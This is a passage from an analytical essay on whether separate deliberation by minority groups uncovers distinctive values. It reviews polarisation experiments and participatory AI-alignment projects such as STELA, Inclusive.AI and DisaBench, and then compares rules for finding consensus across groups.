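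### Groups with few women and groups with many

The political scientists Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg ran experiments on social position that varied the number of women in a discussion group and the group's decision rule. Women count as a minority here because they often have less influence in political discussions. According to a summary by Abdullah and colleagues, who include Karpowitz, a woman alone among men typically spoke less and was less likely to mention issues of distinctive concern to women. She also got less positive feedback from the men, and others saw her as less authoritative. Men alone among women had no comparable disadvantage.

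In all-women groups, women talked more and often raised those issues, whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. Critical comments affected them less. They also said they preferred more generous support for the poor, and their groups made more generous decisions. Women who started with the least confidence in their ability to take part gained the most from these groups.

These experiments are relevant to values, since how much a society owes its poorest members is a question of value. But the women seem to have been generous already, and the all-female groups made it easier for them to reach decisions that matched their generosity. In the discovery model, this would mean a higher $v$, the chance that somebody voices a concern they already have. If Fraser is right, people will also discover needs they hadn't recognised before.

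Women also raised their distinctive concerns often in mixed groups where they outnumbered the men. If the same is true of other groups, seven newcomers at a table with three long-time residents might raise as many concerns as ten newcomers on their own, and the three residents would hear the reasons directly. Women had the least influence when they were outnumbered and the group decided by majority rule, so Karpowitz and Mendelberg advise organisers to avoid that combination. If the aim is for each woman to participate as much as possible, they recommend women-only groups.

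Some researchers have found more equal participation in real forums. Abdullah and colleagues reply that most of this research covers one design, the Deliberative Poll, in which participants answer a questionnaire at the end and don't have to reach a decision together. They add that the more optimistic studies often don't examine who sat with whom. But Ársælsson and Gastil (2025), in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, cite evidence that minorities have been strongly persuasive in mini-publics and that the final statements represented them well. Being outnumbered is clearly a disadvantage in some settings, but good moderation or more time may compensate for it.

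### The broadband forum

The best-known example of a separate meeting producing an unexpected concern comes from Silicon Valley, where more than 40 cities were planning a wireless broadband network in 2006, mainly to help the local economy and government agencies. Researchers at Santa Clara University convened 12 people to advise on the network, and Karpowitz and colleagues describe the result.

The organisers used a consensus conference, a format from Denmark in which a small panel reads a briefing, questions experts in public and then writes recommendations that every member must accept. Such panels are normally mixed, but here each member belonged to at least one of the groups with the lowest rates of home broadband: people on low incomes, African Americans, Hispanics, older people, disabled people and rural residents. The members shared a social position, at least on this issue, but did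 not all belong to the same minority. The organisers excluded anyone from an organisation that had taken a public position on municipal broadband.

The panel met over three weekends. The organisers had asked whether local governments should get involved in broadband networks, how to pay for the networks and what extra help underserved communities would need. Neither their briefing paper nor their first presentation mentioned privacy or security. Then a blind panellist told the others how somebody had stolen his identity, and several of them had similar fears. Privacy and security became one of the panel's main concerns. It recommended that network operators not track customers or sell their personal data, and that customers on every price plan have the same privacy protection. The panel also added the subject of public involvement at every stage of planning.

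Privacy was not a new value in 2006. One of the organisers regularly taught university courses on it, and had still left it out. In the terms used earlier, a known value gained weight. It also became more specific, because the panel insisted that people who paid less should not get less privacy. This demand was part of a long argument about whether poor households should get free access. Some panellists feared that people wouldn't value a free service, or that it would be worse than the paid one, but a committed minority would not give up on free access. The panel finally agreed on a "free or discounted tier" with the same speed, privacy and security as the full-price service. People who could easily afford broadband would have had less reason to think about what a cheap plan might leave out.

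Would a mixed panel have raised privacy too? Abdullah and colleagues, two of whom had helped to organise and evaluate the forum, think it unlikely that the issue would have become so prominent if the panellists had been spread among better-off people who had anti-virus software and knew the main threats. This is plausible, but there was no mixed panel to test it. Thieves also steal the identities of affluent people, and a consensus conference lets any panel add to the agenda. The panel wasn't an extreme case of exclusion either, since seven of the 12 had a college degree and seven already had broadband at home. (The organisers had required that at least half should have it, so that the panel could judge whether it was worth having.)

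The forum also provides some evidence on whether such groups suppress disagreement. After a first weekend spent mostly learning about the subject, most panellists saw no important differences among themselves. By the end, all 12 could name at least one, and all but two said the process had made them rethink their initial views. Karpowitz and colleagues take this as evidence against polarisation, but it comes largely from panellists' own reports of their discussions. The panel agreed quickly on the only yes-or-no question, whether governments should be involved at all.

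Some of the other benefits concern participation rather than values. For example, the share of panellists who could explain the difference between broadband and dial-up rose from two-thirds to over 90%, an increase of three people. In a comparison group of 15 similar people who did not deliberate, the share rose by only 7 percentage points. The panellists' trust in other people increased by about 11 points on a 100-point scale, although with so few people this could easily be due to chance.

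### How like-minded groups become more extreme

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of discussion among like-minded people. He warns of group polarisation, in which members of a group hold a more extreme form of their view after discussing it. Suppose ten people rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly they agree that the town's chatbot should never correct a user's language. If their average rises from 7 to 8.5 after an afternoon's discussion, the group has polarised. The differences between members often shrink too, so the group looks more united than it was.

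Psychologists give two main explanations. One is that when nearly everyone leans the same way, most of the arguments people hear support that side, and some of them will be new to the listeners. The other is social comparison. People want the group to think well of them, so they move towards the view that seems popular, or slightly beyond it, and those who disagree keep quiet.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how lopsided the arguments can become. Suppose that each of eight people contributes one argument, and that nine times out of ten it supports the person's own side. If all eight are on the same side, nobody offers an argument for the other side with probability

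$$0.9^8\approx0.43.$$

If four people are on each side, the probability that a given side gets no argument is $0.9^4\times0.1^4$, or less than one in ten thousand. An organiser can correct much of this imbalance by putting the missing arguments in the briefing. Social comparison is harder to correct because it can affect people who have read every argument.

According to Abdullah and colleagues, groups seem most likely to go to extremes when discussion draws attention to a shared identity, when they meet regularly over a long time and when they shut out competing views. But the most important factor is that members already lean towards the same decision. If five newcomers want corrections and five don't, the group is mixed on that question, although all ten share a social position.

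### The Finnish immigration experiment

Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, tested whether deliberation with rules and a moderator also makes people more extreme, using an experiment on immigration in Finland. They sent a survey to 12,000 randomly chosen adults in the Turku region and used 14 questions to place each respondent on a scale from 0 (against immigration) to 14 (in favour). They excluded people near the middle, then assigned volunteers at random to like-minded groups or to mixed groups with four people from each side. 207 people took part, each for one day in the spring of 2012.

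Each group had about eight members and received the same short factual briefing. Written rules asked members to respect other opinions and justify their own, and a moderator stepped in if anyone dominated or withdrew. A control group only filled in surveys. The next table shows each group's average position on the scale.

| Initial view and type of group | People | Before | After | Three weeks later |
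|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive, like-minded | 42 | 5.05 | 5.73 | 6.15 |
| Restrictive, mixed | 44 | 4.33 | 6.12 | 6.32 |
| Restrictive, control | 194 | 4.21 | 4.70 | – |
| Permissive, like-minded | 77 | 10.44 | 10.73 | 10.60 |
| Permissive, mixed | 44 | 9.95 | 9.90 | 10.04 |
| Permissive, control | 175 | 10.06 | 9.55 | – |

The restrictive like-minded groups moved away from 0, whereas polarisation would have moved them towards it. They did so with no opponents in the room, and kept moving that way over the next three weeks. By then, 11 of their 42 members had crossed the dividing line of 7.5, compared with 13 of the 44 restrictive people in mixed groups. The permissive like-minded groups polarised, but only slightly.

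In the control group, restrictive members became about half a point more permissive without any discussion, and permissive members became about half a point more restrictive. This is partly to be expected when people are selected for their strong answers, because some of those answers are strong by chance and their next answers tend to be closer to the average. Compared with the control group, the restrictive like-minded groups became only about 0.2 points more permissive, and the permissive like-minded groups about 0.8 points more. The comparison is rough because the groups started from different positions, but the permissive groups may have polarised more than the raw figures show.

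On the same comparison, the mixed groups also became more permissive, so discussion seems to have favoured one side of this argument. Grönlund and colleagues suggest that arguments based on prejudice do badly when people have to justify themselves. Participants may also have thought that the researchers wanted tolerant answers, although the surveys were anonymous and the restrictive groups kept becoming more permissive after going home.

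The average share of correct answers about immigration rose from 43% to 63%, with similar gains in every type of group, like-minded or mixed. Like-minded groups took fewer speaking turns, about 51 per discussion compared with 71 in mixed groups. Women, by contrast, talked more in all-female groups, which is a reason to distinguish between sharing an opinion and sharing a social position.

This experiment measured opinions about immigration policy. The researchers assigned nobody to a like-minded group for being an immigrant, and they didn't tell participants that their group was like-minded. We therefore can't infer how immigrants would talk among themselves or which values they would name.

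Some groups happened to include an immigrant, which seems to have affected participants' views. Grönlund and colleagues found that restrictive participants who had an immigrant in their group moved about 0.8 points further in the permissive direction than their other characteristics would predict. There were only 28 such participants, and the researchers hadn't planned this comparison as a separate treatment. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, likewise report that a low presence of immigrants in some groups was associated with a shift against immigration. If the town seats all ten newcomers at their own table, the other 90 residents will discuss the chatbot without them. The organisers might then learn more about what newcomers want but make the other residents less receptive to it.

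Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues also compared the people who became more extreme with those who became more moderate. The two sets did not differ in socioeconomic background or in their cognitive and emotional profiles. Both had learned during the discussion and showed fairly high empathy, and group pressure had hardly mattered. A shift towards an extreme therefore does not prove that somebody gave in to the group or stopped thinking.

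*Talking with like-minded people* (Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund, 2017) studied equality in discussion, using data from 207 participants in an immigration experiment with the same two treatments, like-minded and mixed groups. The researchers expected discussion to be more equal in like-minded groups, and expected people with fewer resources to feel more politically capable afterward. People with more resources tended to be more active in both types of group, but those with fewer resources felt more equal in like-minded groups than in mixed ones. This benefits participation and might encourage people to mention concerns they already have, but the study did not test whether it produced new values.

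### Rules, moderators and private votes

A later Finnish experiment tested whether the rules and the moderator make a difference. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Samtal om svenskan*, brought together Finnish speakers to discuss the status of Swedish, a minority language and one of Finland's two national languages. They analysed 187 people in like-minded groups, some groups for and some against the position of Swedish. Half of the groups had discussion rules and a moderator who enforced them. The other half had no rules, and the moderator only watched. Everyone received the same factual briefing and took part in a two-hour discussion, face to face or by video.

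Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues combined both sides into a measure on which a positive number means that people became more extreme. It was +0.31 without rules and −0.16 with them, on a scale of 14 points. The difference is statistically significant but small. It suggests that balanced information alone didn't prevent polarisation, and that inexpensive rules and moderation did. They tested these as a package, so we can't tell which part was responsible. (*Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports the same pattern, but apparently from the same experiment.)

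The individual questions are more informative than the total score. Among opponents of Swedish who talked without rules, average agreement that bilingualism benefits the economy fell from 0.49 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. But their agreement that Swedish speakers should be able to get services in their own language rose from 0.55 to 0.63. Among those who talked with rules, agreement on this point rose from 0.50 to 0.63. A group can therefore harden its overall position while becoming more sympathetic to a particular need, which the total score alone would not show.

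As in the immigration experiment, these participants had similar opinions about a minority. They also discussed a familiar dispute, whereas people in a consultation on AI may face questions about behaviour they have never considered.

*Deliberation in Group Decisions* (Jachimowicz and Puppe, 2025) reports an experiment on whether the effects of discussion last when people have to act on their values. The 216 participants, mostly students in Germany, each received ten points worth €5 in total. Each person first decided alone how many to keep and how many to donate to a local refugee organisation. They then discussed the question by anonymous chat in groups of three, voted on an amount, and decided alone again.

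Groups of people who had all kept a lot became less selfish while together. Their members kept 9.0 points on average at first, voted to keep 7.2 in the group and kept 8.6 when alone again. Groups of generous people moved slightly the other way, from 2.9 to 3.4 and back to 2.9, but this change wasn't statistically significant. In mixed groups, the more selfish members made the largest temporary change, from 8.8 to 6.5 and then back to 8.5. Most groups agreed unanimously even when the rules didn't require it.

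Like the Finnish researchers, Jachimowicz and Puppe sorted people by preference rather than social position, but their result still matters for how a minority's meeting should end. If the organisers write down only what the group agrees on, they may record a compromise that members no longer favour an hour later. A private vote would detect this, although it isn't clear that the private answer is the better guide to a person's values. Someone who gives more after hearing good reasons may be acting on a value they neglect when alone, or may not want to look mean in front of others.

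### When a minority already leans one way

Abdullah and colleagues argue that their proposal avoids the main danger because they would choose people by social position and make separate discussion one step in a longer process. This is a good answer for questions that divide a minority, but a weaker one where most members already agree. In the town's first survey, nine out of ten newcomers wanted the chatbot not to comment on language mistakes. On that question, a table of newcomers is also a like-minded group, and the lopsided arguments and social pressure could affect it just as much. A value that sets a minority apart will often be one that most of its members share. Separate discussion may therefore carry the greatest risk of polarisation on the questions where it is most likely to find distinctive values.

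The Finnish results are only partly reassuring. The groups met for a day at most, and participants in the immigration experiment didn't know they had been grouped by opinion, whereas people who accept an invitation to speak as disabled people or as newcomers know what they have in common. Karpowitz and colleagues acknowledge that their panel did not start with a strong group identity, and that a group with one would provide a harder test. They also note that municipal broadband was a new issue on which people had few fixed positions. This may be true of many questions about AI, but probably not of rules that touch on an old conflict, such as what a chatbot should say about a religion.

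Sunstein himself accepts that polarisation isn't always bad. Abolishing slavery was an extreme position in the United States in the early 1800s, and a procedure that kept every group near the middle would have worked against it. He also thinks that some isolation can help people develop ideas that deserve a hearing and wouldn't otherwise emerge. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that the direction of a shift matters less than the reasons for it. If newcomers become more opposed to corrections because one of them explains that she stopped asking for help after being corrected, the organisers have learned something about the value behind the rule. If newcomers shift because nobody dares to disagree, the organisers have learned about the pressure in that session rather than about what newcomers value.

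Comparing average ratings before and after the discussion can't distinguish these cases, but organisers could collect better evidence quite cheaply. They could put the best arguments for corrections in the briefing and have a moderator ask for objections. Each newcomer could give a private rating and a written reason before the discussion, right after it and a few weeks later. If the change lasted and people named a consideration they hadn't mentioned at first, this would be good evidence that they had changed their minds for a reason. To show that the change depended on newcomers having their own table, organisers would also need to compare them with newcomers at mixed tables.

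## Minority groups deliberating about chatbots

Between December 2022 and March 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind ran STELA ("SocioTEchnical Language agent Alignment"), the main early study in which members of minority groups discussed chatbots among themselves. They held eight online discussion groups with 44 people in the United States: 12 female-identifying, 9 Latina/o/x, 11 African American and 12 Southeast Asian participants (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). The researchers included Iason Gabriel, whose 2020 article had left open who should choose an AI system's values.

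The members of each group came from one community but varied in age, income and where they lived. They therefore shared a social position rather than an opinion, unlike the participants in the Finnish experiments.

### How the researchers got from discussion to rules

In the first of the study's four stages, the researchers prepared conversations for the groups to discuss. They recruited four experts on hostile speech, one for each community, from fields such as journalism and civil rights law. The experts listed typical insults and prejudices, such as calling Latina/o/x people "illegals" or implying that Southeast Asian Americans have poor hygiene. The researchers used these themes to prompt Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, to write both sides of conversations in which a user leads a chatbot into an inappropriate answer. It produced hundreds of conversations per theme, and the researchers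 chose 6 to 10 for each session. They avoided clearly harmless or clearly toxic conversations, partly to protect participants and partly because borderline cases would give them more to discuss.

In the second stage, participants first spent about half an hour alone, rating how appropriate the chatbot's behaviour was in each conversation on a seven-point scale. They could also write down their reasons. They then met for 90 minutes with a professional moderator, who asked them to explain their ratings and respond to each other. After discussing each conversation, they rated it again in private. Each community had two sessions with different people. In the first, the moderator also asked what the conversations had left out, and the researchers used the answers to choose material for the second. With five or six people in a typical session, each had at most about 16 minutes to speak, or roughly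 two minutes per conversation.

In the third stage, two researchers separately turned participants' comments into rules. For example, when someone said an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the rule became "Chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user." The researchers kept rules that only one of them had found. They then merged similar rules from different sessions, which left 38. In the last stage, four experts checked whether the rules for the community they knew were faithful to what participants had said.

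### From a scholarship question to a written rule

One conversation for the Southeast Asian groups shows what this procedure keeps and loses. A user asks what a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley costs, then mentions being from a rural part of Southeast Asia and asks about a scholarship. The chatbot replies that the user would probably be eligible. When the user adds that they have a bachelor's degree and have worked as a software engineer for five years, the chatbot says they are not eligible, because someone with five years in industry no longer counts as underprivileged.

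One participant thought the chatbot wasn't qualified to decide this and should have said so and referred the user to a better source of help. Another worried about the answer's effect: "You just don't want to discourage someone right off the bat". This participant explained that cost can be a big part of the decision to go on to higher education.

Bergman and colleagues present the first comment as an example of a wider complaint that chatbots sound too certain and assume things about the user. One provisional rule from the Southeast Asian groups was that the chatbot should not assume the user's preferences. The Latina/o/x and female-identifying groups had produced similar rules, and the researchers merged all three into a single rule that the chatbot should not assume anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions that the user has not stated.

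This rule is sensible, but developers already had it. The rules for Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot, include one that begins "Do not make assumptions about the user". The discussion therefore produced no new value on this point, but it did produce a new reason for caution, that a confident wrong answer about money can put off the people who most need the money. The merged rule leaves this reason out, so a model could follow the rule and still discourage an applicant by misstating the scholarship's conditions. Bergman and colleagues kept the participants' reasons alongside the rules, and suggest that developers use these reasons in the detailed guidelines they write for people who rate chatbot answers.

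In other sessions, too, participants mostly gave a known value a more specific meaning. The African American groups discussed an answer that attributed the shortage of African Americans in technology to their poorer access to computers, "due to socio-economic factors". One participant called this "partly correct" but said it ignored that state administrations "don't provide the same services to black schools". For this person, a helpful answer had to mention what public institutions had done. The female-identifying groups discussed an answer that attributed the wage gap to the time women take out to have children. They thought it might be accurate overall, but that it overlooked women who can't or don't want to have children.

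### The comparison with developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared their 38 rules with three rulesets that developers had published by 2023: 57 rules for Anthropic's Claude, 23 for Sparrow and 11 for Meta's Llama 2. Two of the researchers sorted all the rules into ten categories. Some rules belonged to more than one category, so the percentages in the table are shares of all the category assignments for a ruleset.

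| Category | STELA (47 codings) | Claude (82) | Sparrow (24) | Llama 2 (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Considerate | 13% | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| Humble | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Factual | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Harmless | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Honest | 11% | 16% | 21% | 0% |
| Formal | 2% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Deferential (putting humanity's interests first) | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
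| Respecting human rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

A single coding moves a STELA percentage by about 2 points and a Llama 2 percentage by almost 7, so many of these differences mean little. The difference in impartiality is too large to dismiss, because STELA has 10 codings for it and the three developers' rulesets together have one out of 121. But counting rules doesn't measure how much anybody cared about a value, since a ruleset that makes the same demand in five ways gets five codings.

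STELA's and Sparrow's rules about being helpful also differ, although they make up almost the same share of each set. Sparrow's are mainly about giving relevant and concise answers, whereas STELA's are about giving context, pointing to sources of further information and warning when an issue is complicated.

No STELA rules were classed as human rights rules, partly because of how the researchers drew the categories. They defined human rights to include freedom from discrimination, but used a STELA rule against prejudice towards racial, ethnic, cultural or religious groups as their example of impartiality. If they had counted it under both categories, STELA would have had at least one rule on human rights. Claude's rules were also more likely to cover human rights because Anthropic had adapted some of them from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

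### Whether impartiality is a minority value

The choice of conversations could explain much of the difference between the rulesets. Participants read borderline answers about their own communities. Many of these answers were slightly biased, and people who read biased answers will naturally ask for unbiased ones. Participants saw no blatantly toxic answers and nothing selected to raise weapons or self-harm, which Llama 2's rules cover. The low share of rules about harm is therefore poor evidence that these communities worry less about harm than developers do. The same is true of the long-term risks of powerful AI, which only Claude's rules mentioned.

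A more basic problem with the comparison is that developers are not a sample of the population, so a difference between developers and minorities might equally be a difference between developers and everybody else. Some evidence supports this second explanation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that impartiality was also prominent in the public's constitution for Anthropic. It was among the ten principles of Bell and colleagues too. In *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024), 114 American internet users discussed how a model should interpret a clip from a presidential debate. They put more weight on factual clarity, objectivity and emotional neutrality than the ten journalists whom the researchers had interviewed. All of these projects found much the same value without looking for members of a minority.

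Bergman and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call conjecture. Women and people of colour in the United States often find that others silence them or disbelieve what they say about their own lives, so they may be especially keen for chatbots not to do the same. Both explanations could be true, since the whole public may want impartiality while minorities want it more or mean something more specific by it. African American, Latina/o/x and Southeast Asian participants objected to answers that treated one culture as the norm. A Latina/o/x participant said it would be strange for a chatbot asked about the United States to bring up gun violence and a poor record on human rights. People from the majority might not think of this when they ask for objectivity. To find out, researchers would have to show the same conversations to a sample of the general population.

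It is also hard to tell how much the discussion itself contributed. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that STELA was not "fully deliberative", because nobody asked participants to reach a consensus, or "fully participatory", because participants neither wrote the rules nor used the chatbot. Without the need for consensus, nobody had to give up a concern to reach agreement. However, one person's comment was enough to produce a rule, and the list doesn't show whether a rule came from a passing remark or from something all 44 people wanted.

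The two sets of ratings could have shown whether people changed their minds and whether like-minded groups became more extreme, but the article doesn't report how the ratings changed. The written reasons would be even more useful, because someone could derive rules from them alone, without knowing what people said later, and see which of the 38 rules appeared only after participants had talked. This would measure the effect of discussion without new participants, although it couldn't show whether a mixed group would have done as well.

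### Rules from all four communities, and rules from one

Several rules came up in all four communities. The chatbot should give accurate information and support it with reliable sources. It should avoid using harmful stereotypes, giving personal opinions, making assumptions about the user, and showing prejudice for or against any group.

Bergman and colleagues also coded the rules community by community, which gave 27 codings for the African American groups, 30 for the Southeast Asian groups and 21 for each of the other two communities, or 99 in total. The merged ruleset had 47. The first total counts a shared rule's codings once for each community that produced it, while the second counts them only once, so the ratio suggests that the average rule came from about two of the four communities.

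A population sample is most likely to miss values that appear in only one community's rules. Latina/o/x participants wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens" for undocumented immigrants. African American participants did not want it to infer people's race from their skin colour. Southeast Asian participants asked that it not use "negative or denigrating language" about a group's culture or customs.

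However, the communities discussed different conversations. The expert on prejudice against Latina/o/x people had already listed the word "illegals", and the researchers had instructed Chinchilla to write answers suggesting that Latina/o/x people might be undocumented, so the rule about "illegal aliens" concerns a subject the researchers introduced. The other communities might have wanted the same rule if they had discussed the same conversations.

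Chance may have played a part as well. In the discovery model from earlier, a concern that a fifth of a community holds, and that each holder has a 30% chance of voicing, comes up about half the time among 11 people. Suppose all four communities hold such a concern equally strongly. It would come up in exactly one of them with probability

$$4\times0.5\times0.5^3=0.25,$$

and in all four with a probability of only about 6%. So a concern that the communities share could easily look like one that belongs to a single community.

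The reported priorities of each community are just as uncertain. Bergman and colleagues report that the Latina/o/x groups gave priority to impartiality, which accounts for 24% of their codings, compared with 20% for the Southeast Asian groups. But the 24% represents five codings and the 20% represents six. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of how Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators judge slurs that their own communities have reclaimed, argues against the idea that a subsample can represent what a diverse community believes.

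### When participants choose the subject

Soni and colleagues objected to methods in which researchers select the conversations and themes, and proposed CALMA as an alternative. In their trial with the AI history tutor, described earlier, they explained the task to 11 MIT students and 15 Indian professionals using examples from an unrelated subject, to avoid suggesting any values. Unlike STELA's participants, both groups could choose what to ask about. The students chose the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X and the history of the American South, while the Indian participants chose ancient civilisations, colonial rule and Kashmir.

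Six students and 12 Indian professionals took part in the final discussions. The students settled on six qualities that mattered in a history tutor, and the Indian group on 11. Both lists include empathy, attention to sources and difficulty suited to the reader. The students wanted the tutor to distinguish majority from minority perspectives on historical events. The Indian group wanted it to include the views of both coloniser and colonised, challenge false premises in questions and avoid telling users how to think. The group also linked accuracy with power, asking for sources that show which interests are behind a claim.

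The Indian group's list was almost twice as long, but its participants had less opportunity to merge similar items because their meeting was larger, took place online and lost time to technical problems. For example, "completeness" is a separate entry, although the definition of "specificity" already says that an answer should cover all the key aspects. The longer list therefore doesn't show that the group had almost twice as many values.

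Participants named the three qualities they considered most important before the discussion and ranked the group's list afterwards. Soni and colleagues say that comparing the two helped show the discussion's influence, but they give no figures. In interviews, the students said the discussion had helped them agree. The Indian participants were divided, and some blamed the lack of time and others their own inflexibility.

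Soni and colleagues did not choose either group for being a minority, and they warn that the results can't be attributed to any community. CALMA is therefore evidence about an open method rather than about minorities. The same is true of *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), which reports four workshops of about three hours on AI research assistants. The researchers grouped people from similar academic disciplines so that they would share a vocabulary. Soni and colleagues still see a use for separate meetings because group discussions can reproduce differences in power, and they suggest smaller sessions to bring out particular experiences.

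### Two groups vote on a picture of a nurse

Inclusive.AI, a project OpenAI supported with a grant, combined discussion with a vote. *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports on 177 participants in two rounds. The first round had 102 people from countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and the second had 75 blind people living in the United States. The first group is a minority only in its influence over AI, since most of the world's people live in such countries. Neither group was typical of the population it came from, as about half of all participants used AI tools almost every day and 73% had at least a bachelor's degree.

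Participants looked at a picture that an image generator had made from the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". It showed the nurse as a woman and the CEO as a man. Each person talked with an AI model about whether the picture should be different, then joined an online discussion with other participants. Finally, each divided tokens among four options, which the researchers had drawn from the earlier discussions. The next table gives the average share of tokens for each option, combining the results of several voting methods.

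| Option | First round (Global South) | Second round (blind Americans) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current model | 13% | 10% |
| Use additional information about the user | 21% | 22% |
| Track and apply the user's preferences | 32% | 34% |
| Add flags or tags to the request | 24% | 33% |

(The columns don't add up to 100%, apparently because some participants didn't spend all their tokens.) The two groups had very different experiences but voted similarly, except that the blind participants were more interested in flags or tags. *Inclusive.AI*, an earlier report on the project by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, likewise concluded that people from different backgrounds shared many values and had a few of their own.

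Some participants used quadratic voting, in which the number of tokens needed is the square of the number of votes, so that four tokens buy two votes and nine buy three. The method lets people show how strongly they feel, but they get fewer votes overall if they put all their tokens on one option. Sharma and colleagues write that it gave marginalised people more influence than a traditional vote would have. But nobody used a traditional vote, and everyone in each round belonged to the same underserved group, so the experiment couldn't show whether quadratic voting helps a minority against a majority.

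In the conversations, many people in both groups accepted the picture to some extent because most nurses are women, though they often wanted several pictures to choose from. But some participants from the Global South thought the nurse was standing too close to the chief executive. One said it would have looked normal if he had been her patient. This was the most interesting result for the question of new values, because the researchers had asked about gender stereotypes in jobs and these participants brought up propriety.

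Sharma and colleagues found no such concern among the American participants and treat it as particular to the Global South. However, the Americans were blind, so they could have known how close the two figures stood only from a description. The concern may also have come up while people were talking alone with the AI model, in which case the group discussion wasn't needed to find it. Sharma and colleagues did notice that people made more scattered remarks to the AI model, whereas with each other they gave more considered answers and disagreed more often. In interviews at the end, many said they had still voted according to their own preferences.

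### What disabled people mean by accessibility

Most of the newer group-based work concerns disabled people. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) describes how Microsoft developed a list of the ways language models harm them. More than 100 disabled people from several parts of the world took part in five one-hour online workshops. With about 20 people in each, that left about three minutes per person. Participants described problems from their own use of AI instead of reacting to prepared conversations. A smaller team of disabled contributors and specialists in provoking models into failure then refined the results in five working sessions. The disabled contributors could in effect veto any category of harm they didn't recognise as meaningful, which gave them considerably more power than the participants in STELA.

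The finished list has 12 categories, and several would be hard to think of without the relevant experience. "Digital strain" covers very long or inconsistently formatted answers, which can overload people who process information differently. Another covers answers that reinforce a harmful pattern of thought. For example, a person afraid to leave the house asks for everything that could go wrong outside, and the model supplies a full list. The answer looks helpful and contains nothing offensive, so a test for toxic language wouldn't flag it.

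The list also includes denial of human rights, with test questions such as one asking for reasons people with visual impairments should not vote. This supports the suspicion that human rights were missing from the STELA rules because of the conversations participants saw. It is not conclusive, because Kim and colleagues also used academic literature on disability and don't say who proposed the category.

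Kim and colleagues then had four annotators with experience of disability judge 525 answers from three models, with two annotators for each answer. The two disagreed on 27% of the answers. Their agreement averaged 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was as low as 0.09 for answers that might express pity or glorify disabled people, and 0.18 for answers that might ignore a disability where it mattered. Annotators also tended to give their highest harm ratings to the categories closest to their own disability. A workshop of blind people might therefore produce a different list from a workshop of people with mental health conditions, and a workshop that mixed the two groups would still have minorities within it.

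Other researchers have asked disabled people individually. For *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), 110 people from seven disability groups each marked up a short AI-written story about someone with their disability. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) is based on interviews with 12 disabled adults about what they tell AI assistants about themselves. The subjects of these studies are too different from that of Kim and colleagues' study for a comparison to show what disabled people add by talking with each other.

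Questioning people individually may be a poor method for some communities. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) recommends attention to "yarning", a form of shared storytelling that fits an Indigenous custom of putting the group before the individual. The paper does not propose rules for chatbots, but it gives a reason for meeting in groups that is unrelated to finding new values. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), marginalised users and health specialists jointly decided what to test in health chatbots. None of these projects brought together ordinary members of a religious minority. The closest case is Anthropic's dialogues with scholars and clergy.

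None of them gave the same task to a sample of the whole population either. The best available substitute is to compare different projects' findings on the same subject. Disability is a good candidate because the public's constitution for Anthropic also included a principle about it, though a very general one. The Microsoft project identified 12 kinds of harm, some specific enough that a developer would know what to change. The disabled contributors thus worked out much of the meaning of a value that the population sample also found.

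This is roughly what one would expect from the numbers. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that 16% of the world's people have a significant disability, so a sample of 1,000 should include well over a hundred of them, and somebody is likely to mention accessibility. Far fewer will have the particular condition that makes a long answer hard to read. But the two projects also used different methods. The public consultation collected short statements, whereas the disabled contributors described specific failures in workshops and working sessions. They might have described the same failures in mixed groups, given the same time and the same request for examples.

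## Rules for finding agreement across groups

When several groups meet separately, each produces its own list of values, but the organisers usually want a single list. STELA merged similar rules and kept the rest, so a rule from one community stayed on the list even though nobody in the other three had voted on it. Other projects put the same statements to everybody and use a formula to decide which ones count as common ground.

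In the following invented example, groups A, B and C make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the participants, and everybody votes on three statements. The table gives the percentage of each group that agrees with each statement.

| | Group A (80%) | Group B (15%) | Group C (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90 | 40 | 30 |
| Statement 2 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| Statement 3 | 35 | 60 | 95 |

### Counting support within each group

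The simplest rule is the pooled majority, which counts heads and ignores groups. If $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the participants and $a(s,g)$ is the share of that group that agrees with statement $s$, then pooled support is

$$\sum_g w_g\,a(s,g).$$

For statement 1 this is $0.8\times90+0.15\times40+0.05\times30=79.5\%$. Statement 2 gets 66.3% and statement 3 gets 41.8%. Statement 1 wins, although most members of B and C don't agree with it.

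Max-min agreement scores a statement by its lowest support in any group:

$$\min_g a(s,g).$$

The scores are now 30, 65 and 35, and statement 2 wins. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process that used this score to draft policies for AI systems. One high-scoring response was that an AI should prioritize reputable medical sources when a user is deciding about vaccination. GPT-4 then turned this into a clause instructing the AI to link to such sources.

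Polis, the voting platform behind Anthropic's public constitution, multiplies the groups' support instead. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the formula for this score, known as group-informed or group-aware consensus:

$$\prod_g\frac{1+N_{\text{agree}}(g,s)}{2+N(g,s)}.$$

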